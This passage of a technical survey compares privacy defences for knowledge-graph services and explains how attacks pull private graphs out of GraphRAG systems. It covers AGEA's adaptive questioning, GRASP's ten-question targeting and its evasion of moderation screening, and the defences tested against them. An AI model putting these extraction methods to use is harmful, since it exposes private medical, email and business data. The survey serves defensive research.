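The first loss is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the model gives public answers a higher probability. The second has the opposite sign, so for each private fact, it falls as the model starts at one end, follows the relation, and gives the other end a lower probability. The weight β sets how much the second loss counts relative to the first.

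Hu and colleagues tested the method on three graphs and compared it with random noise, adjusted to do about the same damage to public answers. For GQE, the HIT@3 scores in percent were:

| Graph | Public: unprotected | Public: noise | Public: trained | Private: unprotected | Private: noise | Private: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-N | 21.99 | 15.89 | 15.92 | 28.99 | 21.54 | 10.77 |
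| DB15k-N | 24.16 | 18.01 | 17.58 | 39.26 | 28.59 | 10.52 |
| YAGO15k-N | 26.06 | 20.32 | 19.58 | 43.55 | 38.52 | 7.56 |

The noise did not depend on whether an answer was private, so it reduced accuracy by roughly similar amounts for private and public answers. The training was much more selective. Across all nine combinations of graph and embedding method, it cut HIT@3 by 51% to 85% for private answers and by 21% to 36% for public ones. Hu and colleagues call the public loss slight, though many providers would disagree.

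A milder setting reduces accuracy on public answers far less, but it leaves most of the accuracy on private ones. With β at 0.01, GQE on FB15k-N kept 97.4% of its mean reciprocal rank on public answers and 68.1% on private ones.

The averages hide large differences between types of query. These are the average falls in mean reciprocal rank:

| Query type | Public answers | Private answers |
|---|---|---|
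| One hop | 30% | 92% |
| Two hops | 41% | 79% |
| Two conditions on the answer | 20% | 60% |
| Three conditions on the answer | 17% | 57% |
| A two-hop and a one-hop path meet at the answer | 30% | 51% |
| Two conditions, then one more hop | 41% | 52% |
| Either of two conditions | 37% | 67% |
| Either of two conditions, then one more hop | 40% | 84% |

The defence works best on direct questions, which an answer filter can already block. It is much weaker on queries with two conditions followed by one more hop, the shape KGX uses to confirm a merger. On these queries, the protected models still had a higher mean reciprocal rank for private answers than for public ones in eight of the nine combinations.

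The second loss penalises only single hops, which probably explains the pattern. Hu and colleagues reason that training the hops is enough because "and" and "or" create no new private answers. But in a composed query, the other conditions still help identify the answer. In the earlier query for diseases that D1 treats and that are linked to a gene D1 acts on, the public treatment fact alone may put E1 near the top. The high rank would then be weak evidence about the gene, so the remaining accuracy may overstate the remaining leak. Comparing each private answer's rank with and without the private condition could test this.

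Hu and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it and adapts. Such an attacker would avoid one-hop queries and rely on composed ones, and might also look for answers that rank suspiciously low. As p approaches zero, log p falls without limit, so pushing a private answer further down always improves the training objective. If a model ranked Toronto below every other city as Hinton's home, even cities with no connection to him, anyone who saw the full ranking could guess that Toronto was the private answer.

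A list of ten answers would hide most of this signal, and its strength is unclear. Mean reciprocal rank can't measure it, because an answer in 5,000th place and one in 25,000th place both score almost zero. A safer goal would be to rank each private answer where it would have been if the model had never seen the fact.

### Hiding single facts during training

Differential privacy aims at roughly this kind of service. The approach in the previous section added noise to the answers, and its protection weakened as queries accumulated. In *A Framework for Differentially-Private Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Han, Dell'Aglio and colleagues (2022) add the noise during training instead.

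Their method, DPKGE, divides the facts into unrestricted and confidential ones and trains on them in separate batches. Unrestricted batches work as usual. For a confidential batch, the method:

1. calculates each fact's gradient, which is the change that the fact would make to the embeddings;
2. shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, so that no single fact has much influence;
3. adds the gradients together, with random noise of standard deviation σC; and
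4. updates the embeddings with the result, divided by the batch size.

Training should then be almost as likely to produce the same embeddings with any one confidential fact in the graph as without it. In Han and colleagues' example, Rose and Sue have the same hearing disease. The model can still use the disease to learn that the two are similar, but Rose can plausibly deny that the graph ever recorded her disease.

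All the privacy loss occurs in training. Answers computed only from the finished embeddings add nothing to it, so half a million queries reveal no more than the embeddings themselves would. This avoids the problem that made noisy answers impractical.

Longer training weakens the protection. After about ten passes through the data, ε grew steadily with each further pass, while the embeddings improved more slowly. A provider can therefore preserve a lot of privacy by stopping early.

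Han and colleagues also found that noisy private facts can be much better than none. Using intensive-care records in which 57% of the facts were confidential, they grouped 762 patients by their embeddings and measured agreement with an unprotected model's groups on a scale from 0 to 1. With two groups, agreement was 0.96 for DPKGE and 0.02 for a model trained without the confidential facts. With four groups, it was 0.28 for DPKGE and 0.05 for the other model. DPKGE also predicted missing links better than models without the confidential facts in most settings on five graphs. It may therefore recover some of the accuracy lost by a service using only public facts.

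DPKGE's guarantee covers too little for a provider facing KGX, because it hides only one fact at a time. Under the basic composition rule, hiding all 37 or so private facts about an average hidden gene in UMLS would multiply ε by about 37. DPKGE also does not hide an entity's existence, since every entity gets its own embedding.

The proof by Han and colleagues may also have a gap. It builds on a theorem that assumes noise in the whole update, but their method adds noise only to the embeddings that a batch involves, so which embeddings receive noise depends on the confidential facts. The proof adjusts for the size of the confidential part but not for this difference, so the guarantee may be weaker than stated.

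### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Neural graph databases combine a stored graph with the kind of neural query answering that Xi simulated. *Top Ten Challenges Towards Agentic Neural Graph Databases* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes research on the privacy of these databases as largely undeveloped and lacking benchmarks for comparing defences. It suggests three directions: differential privacy in training, obscuring embeddings while keeping them useful, and federated learning, in which several owners train a model without pooling their data.

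Federated learning would do little against KGX. It keeps each owner's raw data hidden from the other owners, but the trained model can still use private facts in its answers. Hu and colleagues make a similar objection.

*Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026), a preliminary study, explores adding a privacy layer when the service goes live, without changing the model. Its rationale is that most earlier defences change the training to stop attackers who have the model itself, but users of a service don't have it. A provider could adjust such a layer without retraining the model. But if the layer works by adding noise to answers, the privacy loss again grows with every query.

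The opposite approach is to change the facts before the system sees them. Fu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private GraphRAG*, do this for GraphRAG systems that build their graph from documents. For each fact in the documents, their method, RelGuard, lists ten relations that could plausibly join two entities of those types. It then either picks one of them at random or deletes the fact, with probabilities proportional to

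e^(−εd/2) for a relation at distance d from the true one, and

e^(−ελ/2) for deletion.

The distance d ranges from 0 (same meaning) to 1 (most different), and λ defaults to 1. RelGuard rewrites the documents to match, so "Alice works at Company B" might become "Alice founded Company B". As with DPKGE, later queries cause no further privacy loss.

RelGuard's formal guarantee covers which relation joins two entities, but not whether they are joined at all. The method never links two unconnected entities, so any link that survives points to a real one. And most links do survive. With λ at 1, deletion is never more likely than any of the ten relations, so each fact has at most a one in eleven chance of drawing it. (Some other facts disappear too, because RelGuard removes the whole sentence.)

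The tests reflect this. Fu and colleagues measured how well an attack recovered connections and relations by F1, which combines precision and recall. They scored the system's ordinary answers in a similar way. On one system, LightRAG, with one set of questions, the results in percent were:

| Setting | Connections recovered | Relations recovered | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.6 | 84.3 | 49.5 |
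| ε = 5 | 83.3 | 40.9 | 44.9 |
| ε = 0.1 | 59.0 | 25.4 | 45.1 |

RelGuard reduced relation recovery more than four earlier defences did, including decoy fields, in all twelve settings that Fu and colleagues compared. Its effect on answer quality varied, and on another system, HippoRAG 2, quality on the same questions fell from 70.5 to 52.8 at ε = 0.1.

The default λ was probably not the best choice. In the LightRAG test at ε = 5, lowering λ to 0.1 made deletion more likely and raised answer quality from 44.9 to 48.9, while the attack recovered fewer connections and relations. Fu and colleagues suggest that a missing fact may harm an answer less than a false one. If that holds beyond this one test, a provider that cannot show a fact accurately may do better to leave it out.

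## Can a graph behind a language model be reconstructed in the same way?

A language model that answers from a knowledge graph can also leak the graph, though the attack works differently. With 1,000 questions, researchers recovered 80% to 96% of the relations in graphs of about 1,400 to 1,700 entities, and also recovered the entities' names. KGX used at least 500,000 queries, but on much bigger graphs. Recovery from language models fell as the graphs grew.

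### How a GraphRAG system answers

In most of these tests, the GraphRAG system built its graph from documents. A language model read them, listed the entities and relations it found, and wrote a short description of each. When a user asks a question in ordinary prose, such a system:

1. turns the question into an embedding and finds the entities with the closest descriptions;
2. collects relations connected to those entities, often with passages from the original documents;
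3. puts all this into the model's context, the text that the model reads along with the question; and
4. returns the answer that the model writes.

Suppose the toy graph sat behind a system like this and a user asked how drug D2 works. The system would probably retrieve D2's links to g1 and g2, and the model could name both genes. The design hides no entities. The provider will share the facts that answer a particular question but wants to keep the graph as a whole private.

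The attacker can therefore skip KGX's merging step. If one answer links g1 to D1 and another links g1 to D2, the attacker can tell from the shared name that both involve the same gene. The graph with three drugs that KGX got wrong would not be a problem here, because its three genes have different names.

But the attacker has less control over what the system looks up, because a question in prose only influences which part of the graph the system retrieves, whereas a path query specifies which relations to follow. When the model writes its answer, it may also leave a relation out, reword it, reverse its direction or invent one. It may even join the start of one relation to the end of another, so that "D1 acts on g1" and "D2 acts on g2" become "D1 acts on g2".

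### Does a graph leak more than plain text?

Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared two GraphRAG systems, Microsoft's GraphRAG and LightRAG, with ordinary retrieval, which gives the model passages of text and no graph. They loaded each system with 5,000 emails from the energy company Enron or 5,000 online conversations between doctors and patients. They then sent 250 questions about particular targets to each system, using three different language models. The table shows how much of the retrieved material appeared in the answers:

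| System | Emails: entities | Emails: relations | Medical: entities | Medical: relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 7–10% | 3–6% | 23–24% | 13–14% |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 52–74% | 41–74% | 40–69% | 34–72% |
| LightRAG | 50–61% | 44–60% | 26–41% | 28–34% |

These are shares of what the system retrieved for each question, so they don't measure how much of the whole graph leaked. For Microsoft's system on the medical data, the share of all entities that had leaked rose from about 5% after 50 questions to over 27% after 250.

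Liu and colleagues conclude that GraphRAG leaks more structure than ordinary retrieval but less of the original text. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Nearly all the long excerpts that the graph systems repeated word for word came from model-written descriptions rather than the source documents. But in the same tests, ordinary retrieval repeated no long excerpts, while LightRAG repeated up to 298 from the sources. The questions asked for entities and relations, so they were a poor test of how much text each system would reveal.

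The comparison of structure isn't quite even either, because ordinary retrieval has no stored relations to copy, so the model must work them out from the text and may word them differently. Counts of sensitive details are easier to compare. On the emails, the attack extracted 542 to 727 items such as phone numbers from Microsoft's GraphRAG, but 46 to 53 from ordinary retrieval. On the medical conversations, all three systems leaked between 186 and 215 items. Liu and colleagues suggest that turning a phone number into a separate entity makes it easy to extract.

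### Copying the whole graph

Liu and colleagues used prepared questions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems*, built an attack called AGEA that chooses each question in light of the earlier answers. Like KGX, it mixes exploration with exploitation. It chooses between them partly by measuring how much of each answer is new:

novelty = (new entities + new relations) / (all entities and relations in the answer).

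When the average over the last five answers drops below a threshold, AGEA turns to a new topic. Otherwise it usually asks more about entities it has already found, favouring those with many links. A language model on the attacker's side compares each extracted fact with the answer and with the graph so far, and rejects facts that look invented. Without this check, precision for entities on a medical graph fell from 87% to 71%.

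Yang and colleagues tested AGEA on graphs of different sizes:

| Source of the graph | Entities | Relations | Questions | Microsoft's GraphRAG: relation recall / precision | LightRAG: relation recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One novel | 466 | 603 | 400 | 78% / 62% | 93% / 95% |
| Medical guidelines | 1,415 | 2,334 | 1,000 | 80% / 61% | 96% / 98% |
| Agriculture | 1,705 | 1,878 | 1,000 | 84% / 77% | 87% / 97% |
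| 20 novels | 8,259 | 9,966 | 2,000 | 53% / 57% | 69% / 97% |

The best earlier attack recovered 53% to 74% of the relations in the medical and agricultural graphs, depending on the graph and the system. AGEA's copies were much less accurate for Microsoft's system than for LightRAG. About four in ten relations in its copy of the medical graph behind Microsoft's system were false.

AGEA recovered a smaller share of the largest graph, the one for the 20 novels, than of the medical graph. Yet it found about three true relations per question on the novels and about two on the medical graph. The novel graph had over four times as many relations, but AGEA could ask only twice as many questions, so the question limit probably explains much of the drop.

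Gu, Mao and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically in *GraphSteal*. Starting from one entity, they asked about its neighbours, then about those entities' neighbours, and so on. They tested the attack on LightRAG and on a system in which the model explored the graph step by step. The graphs were pieces of Freebase and of MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records. The attack recovered 89% to 96% of the entities, but most of the pieces were small. Recovery fell from about 92% for pieces with 100 to 500 entities to about 63% for those with more than 5,000.

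The hospital results are better evidence of a leak than the Freebase results, because a model may have learned many of Freebase's facts in training and could output them without the graph.

### Ten questions about one entity

In *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe GRASP, an attack meant to recover every relation of one chosen entity, such as a person or product, rather than the whole graph. It uses at most ten questions. They tested it on 50 entities from each of two graphs, again built from Enron emails and medical conversations. An extracted relation counted as correct only if its two entities, its type and its direction were all right.

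GRASP's F1 score ranged from 51.4 to 82.9 across the two graphs and four language models. It was highest with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the emails, where precision was 84.8% and recall was 81.1%. Precision on the emails was 65% with GPT-4o-mini and 75% with the newer GPT-5-mini. Song and colleagues suggest that more capable models carry out the attacker's task more reliably. All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which might copy the graph more accurately or refuse more often.

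The attack also worked under harder conditions. These results are for GPT-4o-mini on the emails, where the standard F1 was 65.6:

- With only three questions per target, F1 was 63.2.
- On a graph built from over 50,000 emails instead of 5,000, it was 52.7.
- When the attacker didn't know any names, 29 preliminary questions produced 779 candidates, of which 700 were real entities. Running GRASP on these candidates gave an F1 of 54.9.
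- When the attacker went on to question the neighbours it had found, F1 was 52.5 for relations two hops away and 33.8 for those three hops away, because errors built up.

Some of the attacks in these studies got past instructions that told the model not to reveal its sources.

### How do the sizes and budgets compare?

| Study or attack | Entities in the graph | Relations or facts | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
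| KGX, simulated services | 178,000–400,000 | 1.05–4.84 million | 500,000–1,000,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | 12,283–18,710 | 22,756–32,889 | 250 |
| AGEA | 466–8,259 | 603–9,966 | 400–2,000 |
| GRASP | 16,370–20,361 | 28,387–34,843 | 10 per target |

AGEA needed 0.3 to 0.8 questions for each true relation it recovered, whereas KGX needed 2.3 to 6.6 queries per fact on the simulated services. A single prose answer can list many relations, and it names the entities in them. GRASP needed up to 1.5 questions per relation, more than AGEA, but it sought only the relations of particular entities.

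It is unclear whether AGEA would be as efficient on a graph as large as Xi's. The smallest private part in KGX's main tests had 113,749 facts, over eleven times as many as AGEA's largest graph. None of the four GraphRAG studies tried to copy a whole graph of that size.

### What retrieval leaves out

The model can't copy a relation that the system never puts into its context. In the email test with GPT-4o-mini, the 50 targets had 634 relations between them. GRASP recovered 54% of these and the next best attack recovered 35%, but every attack missed the same 191 relations (30%). Song and colleagues found that most of the 191 rarely ranked high enough to be retrieved. Many were minor relations of well-connected entities.

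This also explains why GRASP's average recall per target, 66%, was higher than the share of all relations it recovered. Well-connected targets account for many of the relations, and the attack missed a larger share of theirs.

An attacker can copy no more of the graph than the system retrieves. In Liu and colleagues' targeted test on the medical data, Microsoft's system retrieved 4,827 entities and 6,151 relations over all 250 questions. Even if the model had repeated everything and the system had never retrieved the same item twice, the attacker would have seen at most 39% of the entities and 22% of the relations.

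Well-connected entities are a particular problem for the attacker, because their relations may not all fit into the context. Gu and colleagues found that recovery peaked at about 92% of entities when entities averaged five links, and fell to 67% at 20 links. KGX probably has the opposite pattern, since a path query can pass through a well-connected entity without its other relations needing to fit into a context.

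A differently worded question might retrieve some of the missing 30%. Song and colleagues also found that recall rose when the system retrieved more relations per question. A relation that no question could retrieve would be safe from extraction but useless to honest users.

### Which defences worked?

Song and colleagues measured several defences against GRASP on the emails, with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

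| Defence | F1 of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1 |
| Rate and repetition limits | 65.2 |
| Screening questions for bad intent (four tools) | 47.1, 48.2, 51.8 and 65.2 |
| Giving every retrieved record the same identifier | 47.0 |
| Dropping records only weakly related to the question | 42.9 |
| Masking names and other personal details | 40.5 |
| Decoy fields | 14.5 |

The simulated service limited each user to ten queries a minute and blocked any query that closely resembled another within a window of five. The attacker kept to the limit and spread the attack out among ordinary queries. The limit made almost no difference because GRASP needs only ten queries per target. Even a lifetime cap of three would have left most of the attack's success intact. But limits could still slow down someone who wanted the whole graph. Ten queries for each of the 20,361 entities is about 204,000 queries,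 which would take two weeks at ten a minute.

**Screening.** OpenAI's general moderation tool blocked none of GRASP's questions, because it screens for harmful content and a request for business relations isn't obviously harmful. A classifier trained on earlier attacks made no mistakes on its validation examples but blocked only 26% of GRASP's questions. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails blocked 61%, but GRASP still reached an F1 of 47.1, because a few successful questions are enough to recover much of a target's neighbourhood.

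**Filtering and masking** reduce the information the model receives, so they work even if the service fails to recognise an attack. Song and colleagues configured both so that the quality of ordinary answers fell by less than 7%.

The score for masking may understate what leaks. A masked relation counts as missed because it doesn't match the true names, but it can still reveal that *someone* approved a particular contract. An attacker who didn't need entities' names, like Xi's attacker, might be able to use masked answers, perhaps after working out which masks stand for the same person.

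The **decoy fields** defence adds two columns of false endpoints to the relation records that the model reads, and tells the model not to use them in answers. The model mostly follows that instruction when answering ordinary questions, but its responses to extraction attempts tend to draw on the false columns. Answer quality, measured by overlap with reference answers, fell only from 28.7 to 27.4.

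Decoys were less effective on another model, Qwen3 30B, where they reduced F1 from 75.4 to 27.4. Adding identical identifiers and a rule for refusing extraction attempts lowered F1 to 14.8. But recall was still 51.5%, so the attacker had over half of the true relations, mixed with about eleven false ones for each true one. An attacker with another source to check against could recover much of the graph's value.

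The defence also may not transfer well, because decoy columns depend on how a system lays out its records. Fu and colleagues tested decoys against GRASP on LightRAG, PathRAG and HippoRAG 2, using two sets of documents. The decoys reduced the F1 for relations by 0.5 to 14.5 points, and by less than five points in five of the six cases. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Song and colleagues, who required an exact match, because Fu and colleagues accepted relations with the right meaning.

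RelGuard avoids this dependence because it changes the documents themselves. Deleting facts provides part of its protection. In further tests on LightRAG at ε = 1, the attack's F1 for connections was 89.8 when RelGuard could only replace relations and 65.5 when it could also delete them. The quality of ordinary answers fell by 1.8 points.

### Noise, summaries and shorter answers

Song and colleagues also tried privacy-aware decoding, which adds noise to the scores from which the model picks each word, mostly where the model's predictions seem uncertain. On Qwen3 30B, a moderate setting lowered the attack's F1 from 75.4 to 70.0 and answer quality from 26.9 to 23.2. The strongest setting lowered F1 to 53.2, but answer quality fell to 3.3.

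The method assumes that a model is less confident when it leaks private data. Song and colleagues found that Qwen3 was just as confident when copying relations for the attacker as when answering ordinary questions, so the noise could not single out the leaks. Noisy confidence scores had the same weakness against KGX.

Other simple defences have similar trade-offs. Liu and colleagues required a minimum similarity between the question and the retrieved material. Leakage fell, but at a threshold of 0.8 the system retrieved almost nothing for most questions, and the model had to answer from its own knowledge. Summarising the retrieved material reduced leaks from random questions but could increase them when the attacker asked about a specific target, because a good summary keeps the details most relevant to the question.

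When Gu and colleagues cut the maximum answer length from 200 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the attacker recovered noticeably less of large graphs. The effect was smaller for small graphs, where even a short answer can list most of an entity's neighbours. The limit also has drawbacks, since the attacker can ask follow-up questions and legitimate users get less complete answers.

### False facts and watermarks

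Some owners try to make a stolen graph useless. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Making Theft Useless*, consider a thief who has copied the entire database, for example by breaking into the owner's computers. Their method, AURA, plants plausible false facts throughout the graph beforehand:

1. It looks for the smallest set of entities that touches every relation in the graph, or a close approximation if the graph is very large.
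2. For each of these entities, it generates false links and a fake entity with the same neighbours.
3. It keeps whichever addition changes the system's answers most.
4. It gives every entity and relation an encrypted tag that marks it as true or false.

The owner's system has the key, so it can remove the false facts before the model reads them. In tests on four graphs, it gave the same answers as before AURA, and response times rose by less than 14%. Without the key, a system using the stolen copy gave wrong answers to about 95% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Attempts to clean the copy left 80% of the false facts in place and raised the thief's accuracy to no more than 17.7%.

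AURA would not protect against AGEA or GRASP, however. Those attacks query the owner's own system, which removes the false facts before answering, so the attacker would get a copy of the clean graph.

A watermark is more likely to end up in a copy made from answers. *SentinelRAG* (2026) plants knowledge about invented entities in a collection of documents. The owner can later ask a suspect system about these entities, and if it answers correctly, it probably uses the owner's data. The method is designed for text, but a graph could contain invented entities too. They would reach the copy only if the attacker's questions retrieved them, which is unlikely for an attack on a single target.

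A watermark also can't prevent copying, and to check for one, the owner has to be able to query the thief's system. Wang and colleagues point out that watermarking therefore doesn't work when a competitor uses a stolen graph only in-house.
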